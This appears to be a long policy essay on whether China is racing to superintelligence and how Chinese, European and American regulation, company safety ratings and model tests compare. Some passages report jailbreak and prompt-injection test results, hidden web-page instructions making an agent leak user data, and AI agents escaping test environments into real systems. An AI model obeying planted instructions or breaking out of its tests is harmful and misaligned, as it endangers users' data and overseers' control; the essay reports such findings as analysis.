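Officials kept to this line in the second half of 2026. People's Daily Online's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026) reports that on 3 November the planning agency claimed China leads the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of its use. That claim implies a race of some kind, but the agency's next step was to deepen AI Plus. Its priorities include mining, aerial work and disaster response, according to a December report in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

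The agency also puts AI's penetration rate in key industries above 80%. That same week, the industry ministry said that a little over 30% of large industrial companies use AI, according to *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. The two numbers probably measure different things, but the higher one shouldn't count as proof that China has spread AI everywhere.

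In October the Communist Party and the cabinet warned officials against blind investment and "swarm-like" rushes into new technology. According to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*, they promised to hold officials accountable for major losses. A sprint to superintelligence would require huge investments that might never pay off, so this policy suggests that China isn't attempting one.

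The gap in spending points the same way. Transformer compares Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer that had raised about $2 billion by May 2026, with OpenAI, which has received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. Choosing a company as small as Zhipu makes the gap look larger. But Alibaba promised in early 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is still less than $20 billion a year, while American companies together spend hundreds of billions on data centres.

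*The three main doctrines* also mentions a government investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics. This is five years of financing from Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, for companies throughout the AI industry, rather than a national programme. That is roughly $30 billion a year, and much of it would go to firms that will never train a frontier model.

The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it looks. Transformer's reporter has co-written work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues quote him to support their view that China does not yet seem determined to race. Their case rests largely on public documents, which others can check, but the judgement about what Chinese advisers believe dates from 2025. AI models have improved a great deal since, and the advisers may have changed their minds.

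### The case that it is racing

In 2017 the State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race back to this plan. The plan also set an economic target of a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and the industry ministry now values the industry at more than 1.2 trillion. It followed two broader industrial programmes from 2015, Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus, which *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists among China's national AI initiatives. Although the plan is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, it does little to show that China wants to build superintelligence first.

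Later statements come closer. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's small ruling group, called for attention to the development of general artificial intelligence and to its risks. This was more than two years before AI Plus, so at least some leaders had already thought about general artificial intelligence when that document was published without the term.

Company leaders are much more direct. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, and the head of Zhipu has said the same about his. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference that AGI was only a beginning and that the final aim was self-improving superintelligence. NBC News reported soon afterwards that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some people in the United States had noticed. Wu's speech was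 partly marketing, but if Sam Altman's speeches count as evidence that OpenAI is racing, Wu's should count as evidence that Alibaba is.

A Chinese effort to build AGI might also look different from an American one. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, think true AGI will need a body that can act in the world. The industry ministry's plans for research on brain-inspired AI and world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave) could be part of such an effort, or could just as well be ordinary support for robotics. An analyst who looks only for giant language models would miss an effort of this kind, but not every robotics project is part of one.

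The newest evidence concerns computing power. In May 2026 Transformer reported no concerted move by the government to centralise it, which a serious state programme would need. On 26 November three government bodies published a roadmap for 2030 that gives some evidence of such a move. According to Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026), the roadmap includes clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards (the processors that train and run AI) and a unified national platform to monitor and schedule computing resources.

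A government that can monitor and direct the country's chips is closer to being able to gather them for one project. But electricity grid operators also monitor and schedule supply, and *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026) places the computing network alongside networks for water, electricity and logistics. The roadmap does not assign the chips to any AGI developer.

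A cluster of 10,000 cards would need about four years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for the training of Grok 4, if each card performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% of that is useful work. With 100,000 cards it would need less than five months. Officials quoted in an August report in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) put China's total capacity at 2,185 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough to finish the training in about a week if every chip could work on it at the same 40%. In practice the chips have many owners and other uses, and official totals may mix different number formats. The sign to look for is therefore one developer with a very large share of the chips.

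Travel limits are the closest China has come to treating AI researchers like weapons scientists. In 2025 the authorities reportedly told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. China had long applied such restrictions to nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

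The government has also stopped technology from leaving through a sale. It made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation.

Most of the reports about travel approvals rely on one news agency's anonymous sources, so their number adds little evidence. The published rules are narrower. At the end of July the State Council issued regulations that allow exit bans for people who break technology export rules in a way that could harm industrial or technological security, according to Herald Business' *China tightens exit rules to curb technology and talent outflows*. The rules took effect on 15 September. Critics quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) worry that officials could apply the vague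 wording too broadly, but the rules do not target AI staff specifically.

All this shows that Beijing regards AI expertise as a strategic asset, but not what it wants to build with it. A government that cared only about factories and chips would also want to keep its best engineers. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, told Information Age that the restrictions were unsurprising given American companies' enormous salaries (*China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*). Chinese developers also still publish many of their strong models for anyone to download, which a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to do.

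### The same tests in the United States

The United States looks more like it is racing than China does, judging by their stated goals, because none of the Chinese plans contains anything as blunt as the American statements. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect these examples in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), along with arguments from Altman and Amodei that democracies must get to AGI before authoritarian states.

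But it isn't clear that Washington is racing towards superintelligence either. Congress has not set up the programme its commission recommended. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then in charge of the administration's AI policy, described winning as having the world run on American technology. The government has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, with conditions. Rendall and colleagues take such sales as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

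Judged by computing power, spending and personnel, the US government would not appear to be racing to superintelligence. Companies own and pay for the largest clusters, and OpenAI's researchers are not known to need permission to travel. But several of these companies openly say they are trying to build AGI, and they have far more money for it than their Chinese rivals, so checking only for a state project would miss their efforts.

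It is more sensible to ask about governments and companies separately, in both countries. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, does this by describing two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The race among companies is easy to document, but a race between the superpowers is harder to establish because it requires evidence that both governments have the same goal. The American government talks about a race but has not agreed on what winning would mean, and the Chinese government wants to lead in AI but has not publicly made superintelligence its goal. Companies in both countries say they aim to build AGI, and the American ones are much better able to pursue it.

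### Not racing, unable to race or racing in secret

The biggest difficulty in the case for Chinese restraint is that a chip shortage would produce much of the same evidence. A country that couldn't buy enough advanced chips would train smaller models, spend less on data centres and concentrate on cheap, practical uses, whatever its leaders wanted. Liang said in his 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. That helps explain the present strategy, but also implies that it could change if chips became plentiful.

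China's response to the H200 chip offers some evidence about whether it is racing to superintelligence. Donald Trump said that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy the chip because "they want to develop their own". If he is right, some of the shortage is Beijing's choice. A government trying to reach AGI within two years would take nearly every good chip it could get. A government preparing for a longer contest might accept weaker computers for now in order to build an industry that Washington can't cut off. A government that simply wanted to protect its chip makers might do the same. Chinese chip makers hold 41% of the home market for AI accelerators, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. The refusal is therefore evidence against a two-year push for AGI, but it doesn't rule out a longer race. This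 evidence also depends on Trump's account, and he has his own reasons for describing the chip trade as he does.

Better evidence would come from things that look different depending on what China is doing.

| Observation | Not racing | Unable to race | Racing in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced chips become available | Most go to serving customers | The largest training runs grow quickly | Chips disappear from public view |
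| New data centres | Customers and uses are easy to identify | Developers compete for every large site | Huge electricity demand with no plausible customer |
| Leading researchers | They publish and change jobs freely | They publish ways to manage with fewer chips | Several fall silent or join unnamed institutes |
| Chip smuggling | Small, for resale | Large, for known developers | Large, for buyers nobody can trace |

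None of these signs is conclusive alone. DeepSeek's researchers might fall silent because the company wants to protect a product, and a data centre with no obvious customer might serve the army or a bank. Several signs together would be much harder to explain away. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contains a similar list for intelligence agencies: how much grid power data centres use, the effect of export controls and smuggling, and the most important organisations and researchers. Power use is especially helpful to track because a large training cluster uses far too much electricity to hide easily, though outsiders may not learn what it is computing.

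How much an observation should change an estimate depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gives a secret Chinese race a 10% chance, then reads an official plan that does not mention AGI. If she would expect that omission 95% of the time without a secret race and 80% of the time with one, her estimate should fall only to about 8.6%. Suppose instead that a thorough search of satellite images and grid data finds no unexplained giant data centre. If she would expect that result 95% of the time without a secret race but only 30% with one, her estimate should fall from 10% to about 3.4%. The search is much stronger evidence than the plan, provided that it was thorough.

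Secrecy has made rivals look both more and less dangerous than they were. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project feared a German bomb, but by late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The project continued, and some participants later regretted their part in it. The Soviet Union used a civilian drug organisation as cover for its enormous biological weapons programme, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

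Claims about a secret Chinese project therefore need evidence of their own. According to Transformer, the *New Yorker* reported that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. An analyst shouldn't treat the lack of proof as a sign that Beijing hides things well, because then no observation could lower her estimate of how likely such a project is.

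The public record up to early December 2026 best supports the view that China is not sprinting to superintelligence and is partly unable to. Its spending, official targets and reported refusal of H200s all suggest that it is not making an all-out effort, though the chip shortage makes it impossible to say what China would do if it had enough chips. A secret project remains possible, but the public record can be explained without one.

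### Why the answer could change

China can change its intentions faster than it can build chip factories. The advisers whom Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe thought AGI was far away, but they did not oppose it on principle. A few striking results from American laboratories could convince them that it is closer, as could a Chinese model that began to do much of its developers' research.

American conduct could have the same effect. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" to mean "complete world domination". Amodei prefers the phrase "robust military superiority". Neither phrase would reassure a Chinese official whose job is to prevent either outcome. Even an official who doubted that superintelligence was possible might support a Chinese programme as insurance, and American officials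 would then cite that programme as proof that they had been right. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold.

China is also putting systems in place that would make it easier to start racing late. The October guidelines give a role to what officials call the "new nationwide system", in which the state directs resources towards chosen technologies. A national platform for scheduling chips would show planners where the computing power is, and the travel approvals already give the authorities a list of people they consider important. Each has an ordinary use, but together they could shorten the time between a decision to race and a serious attempt. An analyst who concludes that China isn't racing should therefore date that conclusion and recheck the data on chips and electricity before reusing it.

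## Comparing how China and others handle the risks

A country that isn't racing to superintelligence can still cause a catastrophe by releasing a dangerous model or losing control of one. Some people call Chinese developers unusually careless with these risks because they publish powerful models with weak safeguards. Others think China controls AI unusually tightly because companies must register their chatbots before the public can use them. Both could be right, since the first claim is about what companies do and the second is about what the law requires.

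Many comparisons are misleading because they set one country's law against another country's practice. Comparing China's registration rules with the conduct of a careless American company makes China look stricter, while comparing DeepSeek's test results with California's statutes makes China look more lax. Analysts should compare laws with laws, company policies with company policies, and test results with test results.

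### What the law requires

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, has issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and, since August 2023, generative AI. Before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion, a company must assess its security and register it. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. Neither the European Union nor California requires companies to get approval before launching a general chatbot.

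These assessments mostly concern the content of a model's answers. The 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The rest include discrimination, theft of trade secrets and unreliable answers. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The list does not include helping someone make a pathogen or escaping human control.

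Reading Chinese censorship rules as rules against catastrophe is therefore a mistake. The two are easy to confuse because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", including the security of the government. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that key parts of China's official view of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Political requirements have also spread further into the technical standards for generative AI, according to a July 2026 study cited in Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026).

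The rules show that the Chinese state can make companies test a model and delay its launch. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this point about the registry and the companies' self-assessments, which regulators could use to address frontier risks if they became worried about them. An analyst can count this as a capacity that China has and the United States mostly lacks, without assuming that China already uses it for frontier risks.

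Some Chinese rules have little to do with politics. The rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, ban AI partners for minors, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains. The draft from December 2025 also required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide. A similar California law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind children at least every three hours to take a break. China goes further by banning a whole kind of product for minors, but both governments are worried about harm to children and suicidal users.

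The differences are larger for catastrophic risks.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties usually above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| **Before release** | Security assessment and registration, if the service could influence opinion | Testing and documentation, but no licence | A published report on the model, but no licence |
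| **Catastrophic risks** | Mainly voluntary frameworks and standards | A duty to assess and reduce them | A duty to publish a plan for them and report serious incidents |

European and Californian law is stricter about catastrophic risk than Chinese law, which focuses more tightly on what reaches the Chinese public. Both approaches leave large gaps. China's generative AI rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, and they do little about a foreigner who downloads the weights. California requires the largest developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from internal use. But the European and Californian thresholds depend on computing power, and Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, is below both. A developer that learns to build strong models with few chips could therefore be exempt from the strictest duties. The United States has no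 federal equivalent of the Californian law, although New York's version takes effect in January 2027.

Chinese officials have started to pay more attention to catastrophic risk, mostly in non-binding documents. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could escape human control but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to issue 24 of *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The newsletter also reports that in September 2026 the regulator itself drew attention to loss of control and to AI's effect on biological risk, and a national standards committee released the third version of its safety framework.

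It is too early to tell whether this has changed what regulators check. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) visited the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July and reported, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, that Chinese laboratories treat safety mainly as legal compliance and that regulators focus on content. If companies do only what the rules demand, adding one test to the registration process to check whether models help users with pathogens might change company behaviour more than several voluntary frameworks would.

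Chinese authorities can react quickly to a problem they can already see. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, leak its users' data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety. A standards report on agents also included limits on their autonomy. Most of the report dealt with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and similar faults, which are more ordinary than an AI takeover but require some of the same controls.

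### What companies publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers. Seven outside reviewers graded them in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June, and each reviewer chose their own weights. The overall score is the average of the six area scores and ranges from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Home of owner | Overall score | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
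|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | 0.88 | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
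| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, but most of the difference comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI average just under 1, and xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Mistral came last even though it works under European law. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), also found three American companies well ahead of a mixed group of Chinese and American ones. These grades support the claim that Chinese developers do less about safety than the best American ones, but not the claim that only China has careless developers.

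Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, where both beat Meta and xAI. The evidence in that category includes the models' scores on safety benchmarks. They did much worse where grades depend on published documents. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, which explains what dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation, and one reviewer described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

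Low grades can result from secrecy as well as carelessness. The reviewers relied mainly on public evidence and couldn't verify what companies told them. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A few indicators also suit Western companies better. Two of the ten on information sharing concern a G7 reporting scheme and an EU code of practice, and China belongs to neither bloc. Another indicator gives companies credit for supporting a statement the institute itself organised against building superintelligence. To reduce this kind of bias, the institute briefed reviewers on Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers, Zeng Yi, works in Beijing.

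The index also covers only three Chinese companies, a small sample of the country's industry. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. The index leaves out Moonshot, which made the strongest open-weight model of November 2026.

A published framework also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models become too dangerous, in some cases because a competitor might not pause. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments it signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The American frameworks are better evidence of what companies test for than of what they would give up for safety. *Emergency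 Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a LessWrong post, calls the American measures "commendable but insufficient" but still recommends that Chinese companies copy them. That seems right, because a company has to test for a dangerous ability before it can act on the result.

People who defend China's record often cite the AI risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, developed with Concordia AI. It sets yellow lines, early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and red lines, at which work on a model should stop. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates the tests based on this framework. This is serious work on catastrophic risk, but the laboratory can't make commitments for DeepSeek or Alibaba, just as an American university can't make them for OpenAI.

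The June evidence may already be out of date. By the end of October, Concordia AI had reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on Kimi's help with cyberattacks.

### How the models behave in tests

Testing models directly avoids some of the problems with relying on documents. In late 2025, Concordia AI published the first results from a platform that tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers worldwide. Its risk index combines a model's capability with its safety, so a model that gets better at hacking can be rated riskier even if its safeguards stay the same.

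The results in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* differed more by company than by country. The GPT and Claude models had consistently low risk. The risk of misuse rose and then fell for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, while the risk of loss of control rose sharply for xAI's Grok. In a test with 31 methods of bypassing safeguards, only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently. The lead of the GPT and Claude models is more credible because the report comes from a Beijing consultancy, which had no patriotic reason to put two American companies first.

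CAISI, the American government institute, reached much harsher conclusions about DeepSeek in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common bypass technique. It was also 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey hostile instructions planted in the material it was working on. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. In the same announcement, CAISI reported how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives, and the commerce secretary called the exercise an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Propaganda matters to anyone choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't measure how easily a criminal can misuse one, so an analyst worried about catastrophe should consider the misuse and hijacking figures separately from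 the propaganda results.

A later Chinese model did better in safety tests than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public bypass methods. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. However, it withstood fewer rounds of specially designed attacks than the closed American models. It also answered dangerous biology questions more often than they did, though less often than other Chinese models. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits, but the testers had not said that the purpose was criminal.

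With only 30 hacking requests, a single changed answer moves the result by more than three percentage points. CAISI also tested the American models with the extra filters their developers run on their servers, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them without such filters. An attacker can also download the Chinese models and run them unfiltered, so this is a fair measure of the danger to the public. It is a less fair measure of Z.ai's care in running its own service, though Z.ai chose to publish the weights knowing that no server filter would go with them. The same would be true of an American company that released a comparable model.

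Chinese institutions have found faults in their own industry too. The state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models, and Concordia AI reports that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, runs a wider programme of safety evaluations. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how companies register for these themselves, so careless developers can stay away. China also has an association, launched in February 2025, that presents itself as the counterpart of the British and American safety institutes. Later that year, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted how little had been reported about it.

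In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August several models had crossed a key threshold on Concordia's platform, and its risk indices had risen severalfold. Judging China's handling of these risks only by whether its models refuse harmful requests would miss the danger of loss of control.

### Why Chinese companies disclose fewer incidents

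In 2026, AI agents being tested at American companies reached real computer systems outside the tests. Chinese developers have disclosed fewer such incidents. They may be more careful, but it may also be that their agents are less able to break out, or that the companies don't notice or report breakouts.

The number of disclosed incidents depends on how many tests a company runs, how often an agent escapes, how often the company notices, and how often it tells the public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents at an American company and a Chinese company each escape once in every 1,000 tests. The American company runs 10,000 tests, notices 80% of the ten escapes and discloses half of those, so the public hears of four. The Chinese company runs 2,000 tests, notices half of its two escapes and discloses a fifth of those it notices. The expected number of public incidents is 0.2, so the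 public most likely hears of none, even though the agents are equally dangerous.

Capability probably explains part of the difference. When CAISI tested how far models could get in exploiting flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. A model that is worse at hacking is less likely to escape a badly built test, however careless its developer. If Chinese agents trail by six to twelve months, they should reach the level of the 2026 American agents during 2027, and a continued lack of incidents after that would need some other explanation.

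Disclosure probably explains another part. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and American companies also face journalists, lawsuits and employees who speak out. In China, network operators have to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but the authorities don't have to publish the reports. The Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai with some real preparation for incidents, but found no clear channel for employees at any of the three Chinese companies to raise concerns.

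The incidents still count against the American companies, since their agents did reach real systems. But they don't show that American companies are more careless than Chinese ones, for the same reason that a long record of laboratory accidents in the West doesn't show that Western laboratories are more dangerous. Better evidence would come from running agents from both countries in the same sealed test and asking each developer how many tests it has run and what it found.

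### What people in China think about AI risk

Foreign writers often base their account of what China thinks about AI on the Chinese scientists who sign open letters in English. One of them, Zeng Yi, signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and he also graded companies for the index. His views matter because he advises governments, but the few people who choose to sign English statements aren't representative of Chinese scientists, let alone the public, just as American signatories aren't representative of Americans.

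In April 2024, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Nearly 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, but about 85% wanted the government to regulate it. About 61% thought AI would not develop safely unless the United States and China cooperated. When the students judged possible causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

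Americans didn't put AI near the top either, so that last result may not reflect a specifically Chinese complacency. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults which of several dangers was most likely to cause extinction. Only about 4% chose AI, while nuclear war came first. The two surveys used different questions and very different groups, so the percentages aren't comparable.

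The countries differ much more in general optimism. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 23,685 adults in 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos interviewed about a thousand people online in each of the larger countries, and warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and wealthy than the population. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Even a gap this large is little evidence of how people view extinction risk, because a person can expect great benefits from AI and still want strict controls, as most of the students did.

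Comparable evidence on scientists is older and concerns timing more than danger. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. Those from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task within about 30 years, while those from North America expected this to take about 74. The difference suggests that Asian researchers in 2016 did not see advanced AI as a far-fetched Western idea. In a 2023 survey by the same team, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 5%. Its 2,778 respondents came from around the world, so that figure does not represent Chinese or American opinion specifically.

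### Nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics

In *China's Perception of Existential Risk* (2024), John Gittings, a historian and journalist at the SOAS China Institute in London, tried to judge how far China addresses existential risks in general by studying nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics. He asked whether Chinese policy in each field reflected any awareness of existential risk, and whether that awareness had changed the policy. He left out AI because he did not consider it a threat on the same level, except where it might trigger a nuclear war.

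By November 2025 he thought China was addressing two risks seriously, AI and climate change. He included AI because of a growing number of research papers, public statements and government documents, which show attention more clearly than results. On climate he could cite both promises and practical changes, such as moving freight from planes to trains. That September, Xi Jinping had promised to cut Chinese emissions by 7 to 10% by 2035, a day after Donald Trump called climate change a "con job" at the United Nations. China compares well with the United States here, though it still burns more coal than any other country.

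The assessment for the SOAS China Institute also looks for signs that China sees the risks as connected. A 2023 government paper on a "global community of shared future" opens with the question of whether human civilisation can survive the crises it faces. Gittings found it hard to think of such a stark policy statement by another major power. The official English translation calls this an "existential issue", but the Chinese adjective, *xianshi*, is closer to "actual" or "realistic". The paper offers few new policies, and none on nuclear arms limits or inspections.

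Gittings checked the 2024 contents of six leading foreign-affairs journals to see whether Chinese scholars had taken up the theme. Only a few articles touched on the crisis. A special issue of *World Economics and Politics* dealt mostly with China's own security, though its last essay briefly covered threats that need a global response, including climate change, pandemics and terrorism. The survey is useful evidence about foreign-policy specialists but not about Chinese scientists, since virologists and nuclear engineers would publish elsewhere. It also covers only Chinese journals, so an analyst would have to survey six American journals in the same way before calling the limited coverage unusual.

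China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is unusual. India makes a similar promise, with an exception for chemical and biological attacks, but the other large nuclear powers do not. Gittings questions how far China's declared humanitarian principles affect its conduct. In 2018 China joined the United States, Russia, Britain and France in opposing the treaty to ban nuclear weapons, and all five can fairly be criticized for that.

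On pandemics, he is concerned that China learned too little from SARS. The government overhauled public health after that outbreak, but the Ministry of Emergency Management it created in 2018 was set up to handle fires, floods and droughts, and was not in charge when Covid-19 began. Early in the pandemic, the Communist Party's own journal admitted to weak disease-control institutions and poor emergency planning. Other countries also had serious weaknesses, some harder to see in advance. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an expert ranking of how well 195 countries were prepared for epidemics, put the United States first and China 51st, but by the middle of 2022 Covid-19 had killed more than a million Americans.

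## Weighing whether a future led by China would be worse

A government could handle AI models, viruses and warheads competently and still do terrible things with the power that advanced AI gave it. Many people who fear a Chinese lead in AI worry less about accidents than about who would rule afterwards. Their argument from values has three premises.

1. AI could give one actor lasting dominance over everyone else.
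2. That actor's values would then stay in force for a very long time, perhaps forever.
3. Rule by the Chinese Communist Party would be much worse than the alternative.

If all three premises are true, it could be worth accepting a greater risk of losing control of AI to keep China from leading. The first two apply to any country, including the United States. Only the third is about China. It compares two futures, and evidence that the Chinese Communist Party governs badly is about only one of them.

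### The case for a democratic lead

The best-known version is "The Free World Must Prevail" in *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published online in June 2024. He supports the first premise with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because a billion automated scientists would get through decades of military research in that time. He suggests the leading country might even find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines, so that the rival's warheads no longer deterred an attack.

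Others doubt this. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear force even from superintelligence. They also cite writers who expect spies to erase any lead. The Gulf War shows only that better technology can win a war quickly, and ruling a defeated country is harder. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with overwhelming technical superiority and then struggled for years to control it.

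Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator with millions of perfectly obedient robot police and AI systems that check every citizen for signs of dissent. Such a dictator wouldn't have to fear coups and uprisings, as past dictators did. To support the third premise, he lists the party's record, including its reverence for Mao Zedong, whose rule killed tens of millions of people, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan. He admits that he doesn't know what the party intends, and he doesn't claim that American values are correct. He argues that because nobody knows which values are right, the world should rely on systems that can find and correct their own mistakes. That is a good reason to prefer a democracy, provided that it remains one after gaining so much power.

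His plan for ending the race is in tension with his reasons for running it. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for limits on dangerous technology. The party would still rule 1.4 billion people, possibly with robot police of its own, so most of the benefit of winning would go to people outside China.

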